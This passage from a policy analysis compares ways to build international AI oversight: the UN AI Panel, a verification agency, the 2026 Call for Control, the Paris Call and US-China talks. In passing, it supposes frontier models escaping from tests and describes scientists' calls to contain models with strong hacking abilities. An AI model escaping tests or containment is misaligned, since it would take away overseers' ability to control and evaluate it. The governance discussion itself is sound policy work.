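Separate organisations work well for radiation, but Pouget and colleagues explain why that example may not transfer to AI. The UN's radiation committee studies a fairly stable science and doesn't assess the technology's economic benefits, and an AI panel would have neither advantage. Two separate bodies could still sign an agreement to exchange observers, share some staff and request reports from each other. Pouget and colleagues discuss such links between two scientific reports, not between a panel and an inspectorate, but their warning applies to both cases. If one body can't publish until the other is ready, the slower one delays the other, and both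 come under pressure to make their conclusions match.

Creating two organs under one treaty would come close to what the American committee wanted, because the scientists and the inspectors would keep different jobs and stay in touch. The treaty could protect the scientists' control of their text and give them access to inspection records. But a state that rejected the treaty would probably reject the panel's science too, and a crisis over one inspection could put the panel's budget at risk.

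An advisory board inside the agency is quick and cheap, but less independent than its members may feel. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* describes the organisation's staff as managing both sides of the exchange, helping scientists reach a consensus and helping decision-makers consider it. An agency's staff could similarly shape a board's advice by choosing the agenda and the papers. Being inside doesn't guarantee access to information either, as the chemical weapons board found with Novichoks. A treaty would have to give the board a right to see inspection results instead of leaving that decision to the head of the agency.

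The best arrangement is probably a separate panel combined with a small technical board inside the agency. The UN AI Panel already exists outside any agency, and it could go on publishing broad findings that oblige the agency only to reply. The agency's board, with people from national AI institutes, could turn those findings into tests and decision rules. A measured result, rather than a sentence in the Panel's report, would then trigger an inspection. States would still argue over the tests and try to get their own people onto the board. But they would have to argue in advance and over details such as the number of runs, where a bad argument is easier to spot than in a paragraph about emerging risks.

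The Panel and the board would sometimes disagree, as IARC and EFSA did over glyphosate. EU food law has a sensible rule for disagreements between EFSA and other EU bodies. They must either resolve the difference or publish a joint document that sets out the disputed points and the gaps in the data. IARC is not an EU body, so the rule did not apply to that dispute. An AI treaty could impose the same rule on the Panel and the board, with a deadline of a few weeks if a model was about to go on sale.

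## Who would join, and which body comes first

Two Americans sit on the UN AI Panel, although the United States voted against appointing it. AP (2026) identified them as Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, who have both been university professors. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so neither needed the US government's consent, but an inspector would need it to enter a data centre in Virginia.

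A scientific panel can include every country, because those without an AI developer can still nominate scientists, and its findings probably carry more weight when more countries take part. A verification agency depends instead on the few states that host frontier developers. Its inspectors could see most frontier models if only the United States and China joined, but very few if 190 other countries joined without them.

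Earlier treaties dealt with this problem in the clause that sets when they take effect. The IAEA's Statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from a list of five countries (Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States), so no single power could block it. The test-ban treaty needs ratification by all 44 countries on a list, which is why it is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls.

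An AI treaty could copy the ozone clause and count computing power, but the United States has so much computing power that it could probably block the treaty alone. The IAEA's clause is harder to copy because only two countries are indispensable in AI. If the treaty could take effect without one of them, the other would have little reason to join.

### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. In the text on the Finnish president's website, they ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. They also ask UN members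 to explore creating an institution to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first signatories came from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Some reports gave 21 or 22 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

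The Call commits nobody to anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Its timing helped, because the UN AI Panel published its brief on loss of control the same day, and Guterres welcomed both in one statement, according to WAM (2026). A Panel finding and a proposal for an agency had come out together for the first time, though the leaders drafted their text separately and did not cite the brief.

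The countries that did not sign are more important. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. Italy and Poland did not sign either. reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, notes that the governments pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI and do not host the leading developers. Some of them still have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres.

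The organisers seem to have written the text with the absentees in mind. Stubb would personally like a new UN body similar to the IAEA, as InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports, but he left the form open so that governments wary of the UN could still join. The leaders also chose not to ask for a pause in AI development. Støre, who told Norwegian media that the institution would resemble the IAEA, thinks the G7 and the G20 could move faster than the UN because they are more focused.

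France was still missing on 24 September, and ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that it might prefer to lead its own initiative. It did so in November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and seven AI companies. The meeting produced a declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

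The Paris Call goes further than the Call for Control on methods. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes promises to evaluate models within a common framework, publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down. But on institutions, the signatories agreed only to study a mechanism for international cooperation. The presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

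The US Treasury secretary and the British and Japanese prime ministers joined the Paris meeting, so it reached some governments that the September text had not. Britain's Andy Burnham wants to negotiate an AI agreement through the G20, which his country will chair in 2027. Canada's Mark Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability". He used to chair the Financial Stability Board, the model for Bremmer and Suleyman's crisis board.

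### The United States and China

The United States did not block the UN AI Panel when the General Assembly adopted its terms of reference by consensus in August 2025. By February 2026, however, it wanted a recorded vote on the Panel's members, which it lost by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining it. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records the American complaint that the Panel was a "significant overreach". The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

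American officials took the same position in September, when France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for close cooperation and limits on AI. According to CNews, a Russian technology news site, he accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their lead through monopoly and digital hegemony.

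Two days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States made an agreement with China anyway. It announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States therefore seems to object more to arrangements in which many other states have a vote than to international arrangements as such. That leaves some room for an agency, but probably one with very few members.

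The United States has reasons for its position beyond a dislike of the UN. Trump told the General Assembly that his country was far ahead in AI and meant to stay there, and the leader in a technology has the most secrets to lose to inspectors. Lovelace's worry about other governments' influence also has some basis, since every state on an agency's board would have a say in whom it investigated.

China is friendlier to the UN, but that does not mean it supports inspection. It voted for the Panel but did not sign the Call. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised cooperation and wider access to AI for developing countries, and did not include inspections of developers. Many governments would welcome such a body, but it would do little of a verification agency's work.

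### A vote about the Panel

In November Russia proposed a resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, with a title about supporting the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft affirmed the UN's role in talks on non-military AI, and Russian diplomats said it also warned against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57.

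EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release, while Kommersant and other Russian outlets report 42. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. It usually confirms what its committees approve because the same states vote in both.

Many of the 57 states that opposed the draft had voted for the Panel in February, so the shift from consensus to 117–2 and then to 79–57 does not show a collapse in support for the Panel. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before anyone had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted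 yes but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

Even so, the vote shows a weakness of universal membership. Any government can propose a text about the Panel, and a majority that includes neither the main funders nor the United States can pass it. That does limited damage while the Panel only writes reports. If its findings could trigger an inspection, the same majority could try to rewrite the Panel's terms of reference.

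The table sets the main governments' positions side by side.

| Government | Call for Control at launch | Russian draft in November | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Did not sign | Objected | Direct talks with China |
| China | Did not sign | Voted for | A role for the UN, and its own cooperation organisation |
| United Kingdom | Did not sign | Objected that it lacked consensus | An agreement through the G20 |
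| France | Did not sign | Objected, through the EU | The Paris Call, and perhaps a mechanism to follow it |
| Japan | Did not sign | Voted against | Technical exchanges, with each state free to oversee models its own way |
| Canada | Signed | Objected to the procedure | A body for technological stability |
| Norway | Signed | Voted against | An institution like the IAEA |
| Russia | Did not sign | Proposed it | UN talks on non-military AI |

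No government in the table that hosts a leading developer has asked for international inspectors.

### Panel first, agency later

The UN has in effect chosen to start with the panel. Its advisers recommended one in 2024 and left the agency for later. The best argument for this order is that states will not admit inspectors to look for a danger they don't believe in. Governments followed the same order on climate, signing the climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report. A panel is also cheap and easy to start, and the UN's already exists.

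"After consensus" could mean after scientists agree or after governments do. Scientists on the Panel might agree that some models can escape from tests while governments still disagree about whether an international body should act. The Panel can help with scientific agreement, but most of the disputes in 2026 were about sovereignty, procedure and access to technology, which another report on the risks won't settle.

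The main risk is that the Panel becomes a substitute for action, which could happen even if everyone acts in good faith. An honest annual report on a young science always lists open questions, so a government that would rather not decide can always say it is waiting for the next report. Opponents of an agency might even become generous supporters of the Panel. The Call's signatories came from 20 countries, so at least 97 of the 117 countries that voted for the Panel in February did not back the proposal for an agency at its launch. Many of them had perhaps not considered it yet, but these governments have so far endorsed only the Panel, the cheaper of the two bodies.

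Delay is also more harmful with AI than it was with climate. The IAEA began work in 1957, about four years after the United States proposed it. In four years, the computation needed to train a model of a given capability could fall by a factor of 81 or more. If governments waited for several annual reports from the panel before starting to negotiate an agency, it might open with far too many places to inspect.

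Governments could reduce this risk by committing to vote on an agency within a year of receiving a brief from the Panel. The brief would answer a narrow question, such as whether existing tests can show if a model is safe to connect to the internet. A government could still vote no, but it would have to do so openly.

### An agency among a few states

Starting with an agency makes sense if the danger comes from a handful of companies in two countries. Two governments can agree faster than 193, and fewer people would see each side's secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach in their 1987 missile treaty, under which each sent inspectors to the other's bases without first setting up a joint scientific panel.

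The incident channel between Washington and Beijing might grow into something similar. The two governments could first tell each other about accidents, then investigate a serious one together, and later visit the data centre where it happened. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a comparable approach to the Security Council. He would start with targeted agreements that everybody can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, and build evaluation and verification systems alongside them.

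A two-country agency would have trouble persuading other countries that it was fair. The founders could write standards that suited their own companies, or forbid others to build what they already had. China has accused America of monopoly, and other countries could make the same charge against both. Without an independent panel, there would be nobody to point out a danger that neither founder wanted to discuss. If the two fell out over Taiwan or trade, inspections might stop within a week.

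The founders could instead be countries that want an agency but have no leading developers. The Call's signatories could inspect data centres on their own territory and refuse to buy models that had not passed agreed tests, a version of certification with trade penalties. If the whole EU joined, American companies could hardly ignore their combined market. But in October, less than three weeks after the Commission's president signed the Call, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Commission may therefore not be eager to build a second regulator soon.

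The G20 lies between these two groups. It includes the United States, China and most of the large countries missing from the Call, and its leaders have created a technical body before, the Financial Stability Board, in 2009. Burnham's plan therefore looks like the most realistic way to start an agency that includes both the United States and China. The plan would still need American agreement, and the G20 decides by consensus. Most developing countries would also have no part in the negotiations and would later have to decide whether to accept rules that others had written. The November vote suggests that many would resent this.

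### Both at once

The ozone treaty had expert panels and a provisional procedure for handling breaches by 1990, three years after governments signed it. Setting up an AI assessment panel and a verification agency together would allow a bargain that neither could offer alone. Countries with AI developers would accept inspection, and other countries would get a share of the expertise and a say in what the scientists study. Some developing countries seem to want this. Zambia abstained in November because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue, and Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in making the rules.

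A package takes as long to agree as its most disputed part, however. The Panel published a report and a brief within about seven months of its appointment. If governments now folded it into a treaty that also created inspectors, those who feared the inspectors would have a reason to delay the scientists as well. The two bodies also cannot be founded together, because the Panel already exists. Governments can still add a small working body beside it, and two proposals from 2026 suggest what that body might do.

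Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) summarises an open letter published on 13 October by around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The scientists want an international body to set containment standards for AI models with strong hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious security incidents that would eventually become public. They also want frontier models to run at first on computers with no link to outside networks, under independent oversight. They think voluntary promises by companies are inadequate, and they want developers to adopt strict containment now, before governments finish negotiating.

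The proposal's main attraction is that it is narrow. States could disagree about human extinction or job losses and still accept that a model under test should not be able to reach other people's computers. But the proposal might cause some trouble for the UN AI Panel, because a government that dislikes the panel's next brief can point out that Bengio, a co-chair, had already called for an agency.

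Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argued in July 2026 that the UN works only on the "demand side" of AI, meaning its effects on the people who receive it. The UN is absent from the places where companies make and test AI. It has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work and no arrangement for evaluating training runs. The companies and their home governments are settling the rules between themselves. His example is an Anthropic model that American export controls took offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department released it to about 100 American institutions. He argues that once such arrangements exist, later decisions will tend to extend them.

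Accascina proposes starting with a small unit for evaluating models rather than a full agency. It would be built from resources the UN already has, such as its International Computing Centre. Companies would let the unit test their models on the same voluntary terms they give the British and American institutes. He thinks they have reason to agree, because a certificate trusted worldwide is worth more than one from Britain or the United States.

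This argument is partly persuasive. The UN AI Panel relies mostly on other people's tests, and a unit like this could improve the Panel's evidence by checking some of them, even if it never inspected anyone. Company leaders also say they want something similar. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN in September that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

But the suspended model is evidence against his argument. If the White House can take a model offline through export controls, it can also stop a company from showing an unreleased one to UN staff from a dozen countries, so the companies' consent would not be enough. The nuclear precedent does not fully support him either. He is right that a nuclear agency seemed politically impossible in 1953, when two rivals held nearly all the technology. But President Eisenhower proposed that agency himself, whereas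 in 2026 the American government opposes even the scientific panel. The agency that opened in 1957 also did not inspect either superpower's weapons plants.

An incident registry is probably the easiest piece to begin with, because a government can report an accident without letting anyone into a laboratory. The Call, the Paris Call and the scientists' letter all advocate some form of shared reporting, and the United States has agreed to a version of it with China. The UN AI Panel could start using the reports in its next assessment. Evaluation by a UN unit would take longer because it needs access to models. Inspections would have to wait for a deal between Washington and Beijing, which they could negotiate while the Panel continued publishing.
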